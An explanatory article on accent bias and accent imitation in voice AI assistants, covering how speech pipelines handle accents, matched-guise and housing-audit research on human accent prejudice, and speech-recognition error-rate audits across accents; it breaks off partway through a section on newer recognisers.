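# Accent imitation and accent bias in spoken AI assistants

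## Accents, dialects and how a voice assistant processes speech

A spoken AI assistant takes a request by voice and answers aloud. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Users have many different accents, which can affect how the software treats them. It may transcribe their words incorrectly, give a less detailed answer, award a lower mark in a spoken test, or reply in a crude copy of the user's way of speaking. "Accent bias" usually refers to such differences in treatment when they affect some groups more than others. "Accent imitation" refers to the copying, whether or not anyone asked for it.

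An accent is a way of pronouncing a language that listeners link to a region, a social group or a speaker's first language. A dialect differs in grammar and vocabulary as well. A Glaswegian who says "the car needs washed" is using Scottish grammar. The same person reading a news bulletin aloud uses standard English grammar but keeps the accent.

Linguists apply the word "accent" to everyone's speech, as Markl and Lai (2023) explain in *Everyone has an accent*, though in everyday talk only some people "have an accent". Received Pronunciation, the accent of the British upper class and its private schools, is as much an accent as Liverpool's Scouse. The two sound different, and they differ in prestige because of who speaks them.

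### What differs in the sound

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes a vowel by how high the tongue rises, how far forward its highest point is, and whether the speaker rounds the lips. Many English speakers use different vowels in "cot" and "caught", and in American English the lips round for the second. Most Canadians and Scots use the same vowel in both words, which linguists call a merger. The vowels in "pen" and "pin" are both made at the front of the mouth, with the tongue higher for "pin", but some speakers merge them before an n or m.

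The r in "car" is a simpler case. Most Americans pronounce it, but a speaker of Received Pronunciation drops it and ends on the vowel, so the recording contains no r sound even though the word is spelled with one.

Stress is a pattern across a whole word. The noun "content" is stressed on the first syllable and the adjective on the second, and speakers mark the stressed syllable by making it louder or longer or changing its pitch. English speakers also tend to weaken unstressed vowels, often to a short, neutral sound like the second vowel of "parakeet". People who learned English after another language often find this hard, which gives their speech a different rhythm even when they pronounce every consonant accurately.

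### Why "standard" and "non-native" are contested

"Standard" refers to the variety that schools and employers favour, not to a quality of the speech itself, and linguists regard other varieties as equally complex and rule-governed. Once that variety is the baseline, every other pronunciation counts as a deviation from it.

Markl and Lai searched papers from Interspeech, a large speech technology conference, from 2004 to 2022 to see how common this habit was in the field. They analysed all 94 that came up for "accented" and looked more quickly at 319 for "accent". In the 94 papers, "accented" most often described second-language speakers (people speaking a language other than their first), whereas in linguistics it most often describes a syllable that stands out from its neighbours. Second-language speakers were the subject of 37 papers, and first-language varieties of 15. In 15 papers, listeners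 rated how accented a speaker was, mostly on a scale starting at "no accent", and only second-language speakers were rated. One study sorted speakers into "native" (American, British and Australian, for instance) and "non-native" (such as Korean, Japanese and Philippine), then gave Indian speakers a separate scale that ended at "very thick".

The objection is partly ethical and partly practical. A result about "accented speech" might concern Korean learners or Glaswegians, and a recogniser's performance with one group is a poor guide to its performance with the other. Only 12 of the 66 papers on accent variation named the accent in their title.

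"Native speaker" has a similar problem. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, found researchers using it for three different things: a person's history with a language, their skill in it, and their identification with it. These do not always go together. In one of their example profiles, Amy was born in Hong Kong, spoke only Cantonese at first, and moved to Toronto at two. At 23 she calls Cantonese her mother tongue but does not consider herself fluent in it, and English is her strongest language. "Second-language speaker" is a narrower label because it refers only to the order of learning. Amy is a second-language speaker of English even though she speaks it best, so the label does not measure skill or strength of accent.

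### One request through a cascaded system

Suppose a user says "Remind me to bring a pen to the clinic" and pronounces "pen" like "pin". In a cascaded system, the request passes through three programs, which OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* lists as speech-to-text, the agent that works on the text, and text-to-speech. The original ChatGPT Voice had this design, and developers can still choose it.

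The microphone captures the accent in full, but speech recognition, the automatic conversion of speech into text, has to choose words, and an accent can lead it to choose the wrong ones. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from 2022 tests of commercial recognisers, including "pin" for "pen", "cot" for "caught" and "tess" for "test". All the speakers had English as a first language and had lived for years in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, so these are not learners' mistakes. Each word was spoken in the frame "write ... today", which made the test harder because the context gave no help. In ordinary speech the neighbouring words often rule out the wrong candidate, but not always, since "bring a pin to the clinic" makes sense with either "pin" or "pen".

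In a cascade, the speech recogniser passes only text to the language model. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech modelling, points out that cues such as emotion and speaking rate therefore cannot influence the language model. Pronunciation cannot influence it directly either, though the recogniser may still carry a good deal of information about it internally. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify speakers' accent groups from the internal activity of two recognisers, deep into the network. Two of the eight groups came from separate collections of recordings, so the classifier may have picked up the recording conditions as well.

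In a cascade, the text model cannot detect the user's accent if the transcript is accurate. It can still respond to dialect, because an accurate transcript keeps regional words and grammar, such as "needs washed", that can indicate where someone comes from.

In the example, the text model receives "pin" and sets the wrong reminder. Speech synthesis, the production of artificial speech, then reads out the confirmation in the accent of the voice the developer or user selected, regardless of the user's own accent. Synthesis can also lose accents. Many systems that generate a voice from a short sample work from an encoding of speech that has already lost much of the accent, according to *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026). Such a system has to estimate the missing detail, or it defaults to the mainstream accents in its training data.

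### The same request through a speech language model

A speech language model takes audio directly as input, and some of these models also produce audio. Google's Gemma-4-12B processes audio input in a very simple way. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond slices and converts each slice into a list of 3,840 numbers, the same format it uses for text. These lists then pass through the model's 48 layers. Because the model doesn't first convert the speech to a transcript, information about the accent isn't necessarily lost.

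In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity in each of Gemma's layers, using recordings of Americans from eight dialect regions. The classifiers identified the speaker's gender almost perfectly but were much worse at identifying region. The best layer gave a score of 0.25 for region, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.12. The recordings were short read sentences and the regions are broad, so the model might well retain more information about a stronger accent.

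A model can encode information about how someone speaks without that information affecting its output. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a wide gap between what models encode and what they report for speaking styles such as whispering and laughing, though it did not study accent. Classifiers could recover the style from the models' audio encoders with 82 to 85 percent accuracy. When three of the models were asked to describe the tone of a recording, they were right between 20 and 54 percent of the time, with chance at 14 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94 percent of the whispered clips, while Qwen2-Audio identified about 1 percent. The claim that speech language models keep the accent is therefore too general, because it depends on the model.

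Some of them behave much like a cascade. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared several speech language models, answer by answer, with cascades that joined a recogniser to the same text model each one contains. On sorting news items by topic, Ultravox agreed with its matching cascade almost completely (0.93 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is full agreement), and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. In one shared failure, both systems turned "mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. The voices were synthetic and the error wasn't tied to a particular accent, but a model with no separate recogniser could turn "pen" into "pin" in the same way. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade much less, so the resemblance varies between models.

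In this design, unlike in a cascade, two users can get every word across and still receive different answers because something in the voice shifted the response. This can happen even if the model cannot name the accent. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked three speech language models to identify accents in 180 recordings spread evenly over six accents. In 171 cases the reply was mainstream US English. The study still found differences in the help that speakers received, though that evidence, discussed further below, needs some care.

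Current products mix the two designs. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT‑Live takes in and produces audio continuously but passes harder questions to a separate model. OpenAI says that in the developer version this can be a text model such as GPT‑6 Astra. In that case, only the model that talks receives the accent, but a wrong word can reach both models. Questions about the weather and a tenancy agreement might take different routes within one conversation, which makes it harder to find the cause of a difference between users.

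### Four kinds of harm

The most obvious harm is being misheard. For example, a woman might phone a pharmacy's automated line, give her surname three times, and get somebody else's prescription record. This can happen because the system recognizes her vowels less accurately than other speakers', even if nobody designed it to treat her differently and it doesn't explicitly represent her accent.

A voice assistant can give some speakers worse answers even when it recognizes every word correctly. For example, two tenants with different accents might ask how to get a deposit back. One might receive the deadline and a draft letter, while the other receives general advice about staying in touch with the landlord. Neither would notice, since each sees only one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) groups unequal performance across accents under "quality of service" and reports a comparison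 that included 27 English voice samples from a wide range of countries. OpenAI's later *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives no results by accent.

Software that judges speakers can score them lower for their accent. For example, a program might mark down the pronunciation in a call-centre applicant's recorded answers even though any customer would have understood it. One of the papers that Markl and Lai collected recommended measuring the "heaviness of an accent" so that employers could assign staff to suitable jobs or send them for training. A speaker who is scored lower can lose a job or a place on a course, which researchers call an allocative harm.

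The last is being imitated or misrepresented. Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story in a Jamaican accent, and the assistant adds beaches, rum and a "mon" at the end of every line. This is caricature, an imitation that exaggerates the accent or adds stereotyped content nobody requested. An assistant can also omit or distort a group's speech without mocking it. OpenAI acknowledges that in certain languages GPT‑Live "may have a non-native accent", so some users hear their first language spoken with a foreign accent. In both cases the harm lies in how a group is portrayed, and it reaches people who never used the assistant.

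### A gap at one step and none at another

These harms do not have to occur together, because a difference between groups can appear at one step and be absent at the next. Transcription errors sometimes have no effect on the final result. When Billa paired the same text model with a strong recogniser and a weaker one, both combinations sorted 85.0 percent of the news items correctly, since a story about football stays recognisable with a few words wrong. Errors matter more in a reminder, a surname or a dose of medicine.

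Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues looked for the opposite pattern. They used voice cloning, which copies a person's voice from a recording, to ask the same questions in six English accents, much as one speaker performs several accents in a matched-guise test. Two of their three models transcribed all six accents about equally well, with word error rates (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) between 5.8 and 9.1 percent. Eighteen human raters, who saw only the written answers, judged those given to Eastern European and Chinese accents less helpful than those given to US English.

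The human ratings pool all three models, including the third, which transcribed badly, partly because it sometimes answered the question when asked to write it down. The ratings therefore don't clearly show that models give some accents less help even when they transcribe all of them equally well. In Qwen3-Omni, the most accurate transcriber, an automatic judge's average helpfulness scores for the six accents differed by at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Each accent was also represented by only two voices, one male-sounding and one female-sounding, so a peculiarity of one speaker, or of the cloning, could look like an effect of the accent.

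## How people judge speakers by accent

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested machines by changing the accent and keeping the words the same. Psychologists in Montreal developed this design more than sixty years ago to find out what English- and French-speaking Canadians thought of each other. Because people tend to answer direct questions on that subject politely, the psychologists asked students to judge speakers' personalities from their voices, and didn't tell the students that some of the voices belonged to the same man.

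### The matched-guise test

Wallace Lambert and three colleagues published the experiment in 1960, and Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises* quotes their account of the procedure. Four bilingual men each read a passage of philosophical prose aloud twice, once in French and once in English. Each reading took about two and a half minutes. Two other men read it once each, as practice and filler. Listeners heard the ten recordings in alternating languages, with each bilingual man's two readings as far apart as possible, and believed they were hearing ten different men. Lambert's team analysed only the eight recordings by the bilingual men. Each of these is called a "guise", and the two by the same man are "matched".

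*Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher, 2014) reports that the 130 listeners were English- and French-speaking Montrealers with an average age of 18.5. They rated each voice on desirable traits such as intelligence and dependability, using six-point scales from "very little" to "very much". *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (Preston, 1963), a McGill University thesis that followed up the experiment, explains that the researchers subtracted each listener's rating of a bilingual's French voice from the rating of his English voice. If a listener gave a man 5 for intelligence in English and 2 in French, the score was +3. The man and the message were the same both times, so an average score reliably different from zero should reflect what listeners think of people who speak each language.

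Both groups favoured the English guises. Even the French-speaking students rated the French guises lower on many traits, though not on kindness. Kircher explains this by French speakers' subordinate position in the city's economy. English speakers were a minority in Montreal but held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs, and French speakers had to learn English to get ahead. People in a subordinate group often absorb the wider society's low opinion of them. Lambert's team also measured the students' attitudes separately and found that those measures correlated only weakly with the ratings. The team concluded that the ratings reflected stereotypes the whole community shared, rather than the hostility of particular listeners.

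Preston thought the French and English sides of the comparison were poorly matched. The French-speaking listeners were all men, while the English-speaking listeners included women. The French guises also varied, with one man speaking Parisian French and another a lower-class rural variety, whereas every English guise was middle-class Montreal English. Some of the apparent preference for English could have been a preference for middle-class speech.

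His own version used eight bilinguals, four men and four women, all with educated middle-class speech. For the French recordings, half of them spoke Canadian French and half spoke European French. The listeners, 80 English Canadian and 92 French Canadian students, rated the 16 recordings on 18 traits. English Canadians now rated the French Canadian women as more intelligent, ambitious and self-confident in French than in English, though they still tended to prefer the men in English. French Canadians generally rated European French above English, and English above Canadian French, so they were marking down their own variety of French rather than the language as a whole.

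Preston also compared speakers of the same kind with each other. In all but one combination of speakers and listeners, there were almost twice as many reliable differences between two individual speakers as between the two languages. When one speaker of a pair did better in English on some trait, the other was about as likely to do worse as better. A study with only one or two voices per accent can therefore easily mistake differences between individual voices for differences between accents.

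### Status and warmth

Researchers usually sort the traits into two groups, status and solidarity. Status covers qualities such as intelligence, education and success. Solidarity, which many psychologists call warmth, covers qualities such as friendliness and honesty. Kircher defines the status of a language as its practical value, and its solidarity as the sense of attachment and belonging it evokes.

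Listeners can rate an accent low on status but high on warmth, as when they rated the French guises well on kindness. Soukup describes a pilot test in Oman in which a young man rated recordings of his own aunt speaking Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there. He rated her as much less educated in Baluchi, but a bit more likeable.

Such judgements can change over time, as they did in Montreal. In 1977 a Quebec law known as Bill 101 made French the main language of work and education, and the economic position of French speakers improved. A matched-guise test of 111 teenagers in 1984 found that both English and French speakers still rated English higher on status, but French speakers had become equally positive about the two languages on solidarity. The languages had not come to sound different, so the change is hard to explain by their sound. But in a 2004 experiment with 610 Montrealers,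 French speakers again preferred English on solidarity as well as status.

In 2007, Kircher gave 147 young Montrealers a questionnaire and a matched-guise test. They rated English higher than French on status, but the two methods gave different results on solidarity. The participants seemed to recognise that an attachment to French was the socially desirable attitude, but at what Kircher calls "a more private level" they were more positive about English. Differences like this are the main reason for using an indirect test.

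Accent ratings do not always split neatly into status and warmth. In *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024), 109 Italians heard one sentence from each of 20 native and 20 foreign speakers of Italian. Each listener rated the speakers on a single trait, using a seven-point scale. The foreign speakers scored lower on eight of eleven traits, including both status and warmth traits. They averaged 4.69 for competence, compared with 5.20 for native speakers, and 4.14 for honesty, compared with 4.72. There was no reliable difference in how educated, friendly or sociable they sounded. Only about ten people rated each trait, so the pattern across traits is less certain than the overall disadvantage.

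### Housing, hiring and attention

A lower competence score harms a speaker only when somebody acts on it. The best-known test of whether people do so began when John Baugh, a Black linguist, was looking for an apartment near San Francisco. Baugh had grown up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and could speak African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a variety associated with Mexican Americans) and Standard American English.

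*Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes an experiment in which Baugh telephoned landlords who had advertised in local newspapers. He called each landlord once in each of three dialects, in random order and at least half an hour apart. He opened every call with the same sentence about the advertised apartment, and used a different false name and return number for each dialect. The experiment measured whether he got an appointment to view the apartment. The paper reports 989 calls across five areas.

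| Area | White residents, 1990 | African American Vernacular English | Chicano English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

The last three columns give the share of calls that led to an appointment. In Woodside, where almost everyone was white, Baugh got an appointment 70 percent of the time in Standard American English and 29 percent of the time in African American Vernacular English. In East Palo Alto, where Black residents were the largest group, he got appointments more often in African American Vernacular English. Purnell and colleagues compare each rate with a "chance" level of 50 percent, which means little here because there is no reason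 to expect half of all calls to lead to an appointment. The comparison between dialects is much stronger evidence, because the same man called the same landlords.

Landlords would not have needed long to form an impression. In a follow-up, 50 white students at the University of Delaware heard only the word "hello" from Baugh's recordings, a clip of about four tenths of a second. They identified the dialect correctly 72 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

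The difference between dialects in Woodside was far larger than most rating studies would suggest, but it concerns one caller in one region in the 1990s. More recently, Levon, Sharma and colleagues studied hiring in England for the Accent Bias in Britain project. They asked 848 people to judge mock interview answers from candidates for a trainee post at a corporate law firm, and published the results in 2021 as *Accent Bias and Perceptions of Professional Competence in England*. The candidates were native speakers of five accents: Received Pronunciation, two northern accents, and two less prestigious southern accents (Estuary English and Multicultural London English). Listeners tended to judge speakers with the southern working-class accents less hireable, but the size of the penalty depended on the listener's age and on what the candidate was talking about. When the project tested people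 who worked in law, they paid attention to the quality of the answers and showed no clear preference between accents. That is encouraging, although lawyers who know that researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than they would with real applications.

Accent may also affect who gets an audience. Zewail, Sepehri and colleagues (2026), in *Research*, an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, report an analysis of more than 5,000 TED Talks. Speakers with non-native English accents received less engagement from audiences, and differences in content quality or speaker expertise did not account for it. An analysis of existing talks can adjust only for measured differences, and speakers with foreign accents may also have fewer followers in the United States, for instance, or topics that interest fewer viewers there. The researchers therefore also ran a controlled experiment,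 in which accented speech took more mental effort to follow and listeners found the speakers less warm and less trustworthy.

### Prejudice about the group, or the effort of listening

Researchers usually explain accent bias by prejudice and effort, and the TED experiment found both. Prejudice comes in when listeners infer the speaker's group from the accent and apply whatever they believe about that group. Effort matters because unfamiliar pronunciation is harder to understand, and listeners mistake that difficulty for a fault in the speaker or the message. Similarly, people are more likely to believe a printed trivia statement when the colour of the type makes it easy to read.

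Practice listening to an accent should reduce a penalty that comes from the effort of understanding it, but would do little to stop a landlord who understands a caller perfectly from discriminating against them.

Some of the evidence above is hard to explain by the effort of understanding an accent. French Canadian students can hardly have struggled to understand educated Canadian French, yet they still rated it lower. In East Palo Alto, Baugh did worse in Standard American English than in either of his other dialects, though people in the United States hear Standard American English constantly.

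In *Nonlanguage factors affecting undergraduates' judgments* (1992), Rubin played 62 American undergraduates the same short lecture, recorded by a native speaker of American English. Some students saw a photograph of a white woman, supposedly the lecturer, and others saw a photograph of a Chinese woman. Those who saw the Chinese woman tended to report more of a foreign accent, and they did worse on a test of how much of the lecture they had understood. Rubin and his colleagues have since found the same pattern repeatedly.

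The result makes it harder to choose between the two explanations, because an expectation about the speaker seems to have made ordinary speech harder to follow. Prejudice may therefore be one cause of the extra effort. But an unexpected pairing of face and voice may also distract listeners who don't have a low opinion of Chinese lecturers. The effect doesn't appear with every audience. In *Language and Nonlanguage Factors Affecting Nonnative Undergraduate Students’ Reaction to Itas*, Lima showed 55 international students a short video lecture and gave them one of three accounts of the speaker's nationality, which made no difference to their ratings. Being from abroad themselves, these students may not have shared the expectations of Rubin's undergraduates.

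#### The credibility experiment

In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) tried to isolate the effect of listening effort by giving listeners no reason to care who was speaking. The listeners, 30 native speakers of American English, heard 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can." Three speakers had a native accent, three a mild foreign accent and three a heavy one. Listeners rated each statement by marking a 14-centimetre line that ran from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

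Before that, each listener had also recorded a few statements, supposedly for future participants, and the experimenter had revealed only afterwards which were true. The listeners therefore knew from experience that the speakers were reading somebody else's sentences. A Turkish speaker's knowledge of giraffes has no bearing on whether a sentence about them written by an American researcher is true.

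Listeners still believed accented speakers less. The average mark was 7.59 centimetres for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones, a gap of about five percent of the line. In a second experiment, Lev-Ari and Keysar told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech is less believable. The penalty for mild accents disappeared (mild accents scored 7.52 and native speakers 7.47), but heavy accents still scored 6.90. Listeners believed statements less when they found the speaker harder to understand.

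Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that the effort of understanding an accent can by itself reduce a speaker's credibility. Their design rules out one kind of prejudice, the belief that foreigners know less about the subject, but not a vaguer reaction to foreign voices that listeners never reason about. The listeners could not identify the speakers' first languages, and Lev-Ari and Keysar treat this as evidence against prejudice. However, someone can distrust foreigners without knowing which country they come from.

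#### Attempts to repeat it

The finding that people believe foreign-accented speech less has not always replicated, as Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) acknowledge. Lorenzoni and colleagues review the attempts. Souza and Markman reused the original statements with native, Brazilian and Korean speakers and found no difference in credibility. Stocker also found none among French- and German-speaking listeners in Switzerland. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, however, found that people believed Polish-accented English less, and that the gap shrank when they had listened to the accent beforehand. This is consistent with the explanation that people believe accented speech less because it takes more effort to understand.

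Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues at the University of Utah then tried to replicate the Polish study closely, registering their plan in advance. *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* reports that neither the accent nor the practice affected belief. FORRT's *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. The replicators interpreted the result more cautiously because the accent had not affected comprehension either. If listeners had no extra difficulty, the effort explanation predicts no loss of belief, so the result is stronger evidence against the reliability of the effect than against the explanation.

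Lorenzoni and colleagues' own experiment has the same limitation. They divided 60 Italians into two groups, one hearing only native speakers and the other only foreign speakers, from 16 countries, so that listeners would not compare natives with foreigners, which might bring stereotypes to mind. On a six-point scale of believability, new statements averaged 3.58 in native accents and 3.50 in foreign ones, a difference well within chance. Repeating a statement raised its rating by 0.59 points in native accents and 0.65 in foreign ones. If foreign speech were harder to process, repetition should have raised ratings less in foreign accents.

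Lorenzoni and colleagues take this as evidence against the effort explanation, but their listeners did not rate the foreign speakers reliably harder to understand than the Italians (5.07 versus 5.30 out of 6). With 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed an effect as small as the original one.

A better test of whether listening effort affects belief is to make speech harder to hear without making it foreign. Souza and Markman added background noise to the statements at three levels and found no effect on belief. One null result isn't final, but this one tests the claim more directly than the other failures do.

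A foreign or non-standard accent can make a speaker more credible. In an earlier study by Lorenzoni and colleagues, Italians read trivia statements attributed to a native speaker or a foreigner, and trusted the foreigner's more. The researchers suggest that people are lenient towards foreigners, or assume that they know different things. In *Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), 137 adults rated how truthful different speakers were. They rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful, apparently because those speakers seemed warmer. How standard the accent was predicted the ratings better than either stereotypes or effort did. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Kuyucu, 2025) discusses a third explanation alongside stereotypes and effort, which is that listeners find standard accents more credible because institutions give those accents prestige. The 2026 ratings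 went in the opposite direction to the one this explanation predicts.

These experiments give little support to the popular claim that people don't believe speakers with foreign accents. The originally reported effect was small, several teams could not find it, and two found the reverse. The evidence is stronger for lower ratings of competence and similar traits, and for unequal treatment in at least one housing market. The effort of understanding an accent may add to those penalties, but it cannot account for all of them.

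### Objections to the method

Matched-guise tests are artificial, since people rarely have to rate how dependable several strangers are after hearing them all read the same passage. Using one text keeps the content from affecting the ratings, but leaves listeners with little to notice except the voice. Hearing several accents in a row may exaggerate the differences further. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in language models given a written version of the test. Interview answers and telephone calls are closer to situations in which accents matter, but they give researchers less control over what people say.

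A second difficulty is that someone who puts on an accent may produce a stereotype of it, or even something that sounds like mockery, and listeners would then be reacting to the performance. Preston tried to prevent this by choosing bilinguals who used both languages habitually, and by having English Canadians, French Canadians and French nationals check the voices. He still had to assume that a speaker's tone and manner stayed the same in both languages, although a man who is less at ease in one of them might actually sound less confident in it.

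Purnell and colleagues checked Baugh's voices by mixing them with recordings of 20 other speakers and asking 421 Stanford students to identify each speaker's ethnicity and gender. The students identified his African American guise as intended 84 percent of the time, his Chicano guise 91 percent and his standard guise 86 percent, rates similar to those for the other speakers. This shows that the guises were recognisable, but it is weaker evidence that they were natural, because an exaggerated accent is also easy to recognise.

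In the "hello" test, students recognised Baugh's Chicano English about 80 percent of the time but his African American English only 46 percent of the time, often mistaking it for Standard American English. Purnell and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that landlords discriminated more against Hispanic callers than against Black callers. Baugh's Chicano English may just have been easier to recognise.

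The verbal-guise test avoids imitation by using different speakers, each with their own accent, who say the same words. The English hiring experiment used this method, recruiting native speakers of each accent. But the speakers also differ in pitch, pace and manner, and Preston's results suggest that these differences can easily outweigh the difference in accent. Researchers can address this by using many speakers. Lorenzoni and colleagues used 20 on each side, while Lev-Ari and Keysar used three for each strength of accent.

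Soukup questions whether the deception is necessary. Lambert's team gave no direct evidence that its listeners had been fooled, and the young man in Oman rated his aunt differently in her two languages even though he knew who she was. Soukup proposes an "open-guise" test, in which listeners know they are rating one person speaking in different ways. This also addresses an older complaint that matched-guise tests treat each group as having a single way of speaking. Most people vary their speech depending on the company and the occasion, and their listeners are used to it.

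The most serious objection is that people's ratings of a speaker don't necessarily predict their decisions. In the Italian study, one group rated the foreign speakers as less competent and less honest, but those ratings did not predict whether another group believed what the speakers said. A gap in ratings is therefore a poor guide to how much speakers will lose because of it.

Field audits such as Baugh's answer this objection by recording what people do when they don't know they are being tested. US government investigators use similar methods to look for housing discrimination. But an audit can't show why a landlord refused, and Baugh's relied on a single caller who knew what was being tested. Only his opening sentence was the same in every call, so his manner could have changed along with his dialect. Using several callers for each dialect, without telling them what the researchers expected,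 would remove much of that doubt.

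## How much worse speech recognition works for some accents

Most listeners in the accent experiments understood the speaker and then formed an opinion. A speech recogniser can put someone at a disadvantage earlier, by getting the words wrong. These errors are easier to measure than prejudice because researchers can check the transcript against what the person said.

### Word error rate and its limits

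Scott and colleagues give the standard formula for word error rate, in which S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the user from the earlier example says "Remind me to bring a pen to the clinic" and the recogniser produces "Remind me bring a pin to see the clinic". It replaced "pen" with "pin", dropped the first "to" and added "see". Three mistakes against the nine words the user said make a word error rate of 33 percent.

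Word error rate can exceed 100 percent because it counts words the recogniser wrongly inserts. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 recognisers on African-accented English. Microsoft's Phi-4 reached 130 percent on simulated consultations between Nigerian doctors and patients, which means it made more mistakes than there were words to transcribe.

The formula gives every word the same weight. Suppose a pharmacist leaves this message: "So you should not take the ibuprofen while you are on this and just call us if it gets worse." One recogniser omits "so", "the", "and" and "just", and writes "get" for "gets". That is five mistakes in 20 words, or 25 percent, but the patient still receives the right advice. Another recogniser omits only "not". Its error rate is 5 percent, but the patient reads an instruction to take the drug. A wrong drug name would also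 count as a single mistake.

Researchers at the British bank NatWest found real errors of this kind when they recorded 90 people asking a banking assistant about their spending (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, *Mind the Accent Gap*, 2026). The recognisers repeatedly turned "60" days into "sixteen" or "six", so the assistant would add up spending for the wrong period and present the total as correct. In another case, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" became "Hi Monte Santesco last year". That transcript has seven mistakes in nine words, but it is probably less harmful, because the assistant gave no answer and the customer could try again.

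Word error rate is still a reasonable way to choose between systems. Across the recognisers that Haq and colleagues tested, a lower error rate was closely associated with more correctly handled requests (a correlation of −0.93). In one exception, with other voices talking over the customer, a recogniser got about half the words wrong, yet the assistant handled 67 percent of the requests correctly. Most of the mistakes were in filler words, and the recogniser got the financial terms right.

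### The first audits

In 2017 the linguist Rachael Tatman found more speech recognition errors for Scottish speakers than for speakers from California and New Zealand, according to the review of earlier work in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022). In the best-known audit, in 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black Americans and 19 percent for white Americans, according to Scott and colleagues. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) point out in *Lost in Transcription* that the gap remained when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Differences in vocabulary and grammar therefore can't fully explain it.

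In *Performance Disparities between Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition (Student Abstract)*, DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of popular English services was related to how closely the speaker's country of birth was aligned politically with the United States, even after adjusting for several linguistic factors. Ashungafac and colleagues add that the audit covered people born in 171 countries and that speakers from sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error rates. Countries allied with the United States also tend to differ from others in wealth, equipment and contact with American English, so I would not read the result as evidence that politics itself affects recognition.

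The gap already varied between products in the 2022 tests by Scott and colleagues. Apple's recogniser got 24 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 14 percent for white speakers. Amazon's figures were 9 and 7 percent, and IBM's were 21 percent for both. However, each group had only four speakers.

### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models and more training data solve the problem, using 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared the accent with the highest average error rate to mainstream US English, or in one set to southern British English.

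The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers compared with southern British ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers of English compared with Americans. Later systems had reliably smaller gaps in only two of the eight sets. In the British and Irish set, the gap grew again with each of the most recent releases. In the other, the recogniser that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

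Some newer systems were much worse than older ones. On one set of short sentences, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper for speakers of English influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language. Some newer systems also had higher error rates for American speakers, but the increase was usually much smaller.

These results show that a newer recogniser isn't automatically better for everyone. They are weaker evidence about the best system available at each date, because Meta built MMS to cover very many languages, and nobody who needed English transcription had to switch to it from Whisper. Choosing the accent with the most errors in each set also makes the gap look as large as possible.

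### Nine models from three design generations

Speech recognisers increasingly include a large language model, which predicts likely words from the words around them. This could help speakers with less familiar accents by making better use of context, but a model trained mostly on standard written English could also replace what they said with something more conventional.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open speech recognition models. The oldest design, wav2vec2, converts sound to letters without a language model. Three versions of Whisper learned which words tend to follow each other from the transcripts in their training data. The other five connect an audio component to a language model that had already learned from text: two versions of Qwen3-ASR, two of Granite-Speech, and Canary-Qwen.

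The researchers ran the models on about 43,000 recordings. Some came from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud and describe their own accents. The rest came from Fair-Speech, in which people in the United States all read from the same set of sentences, so vocabulary can't cause a difference between groups.

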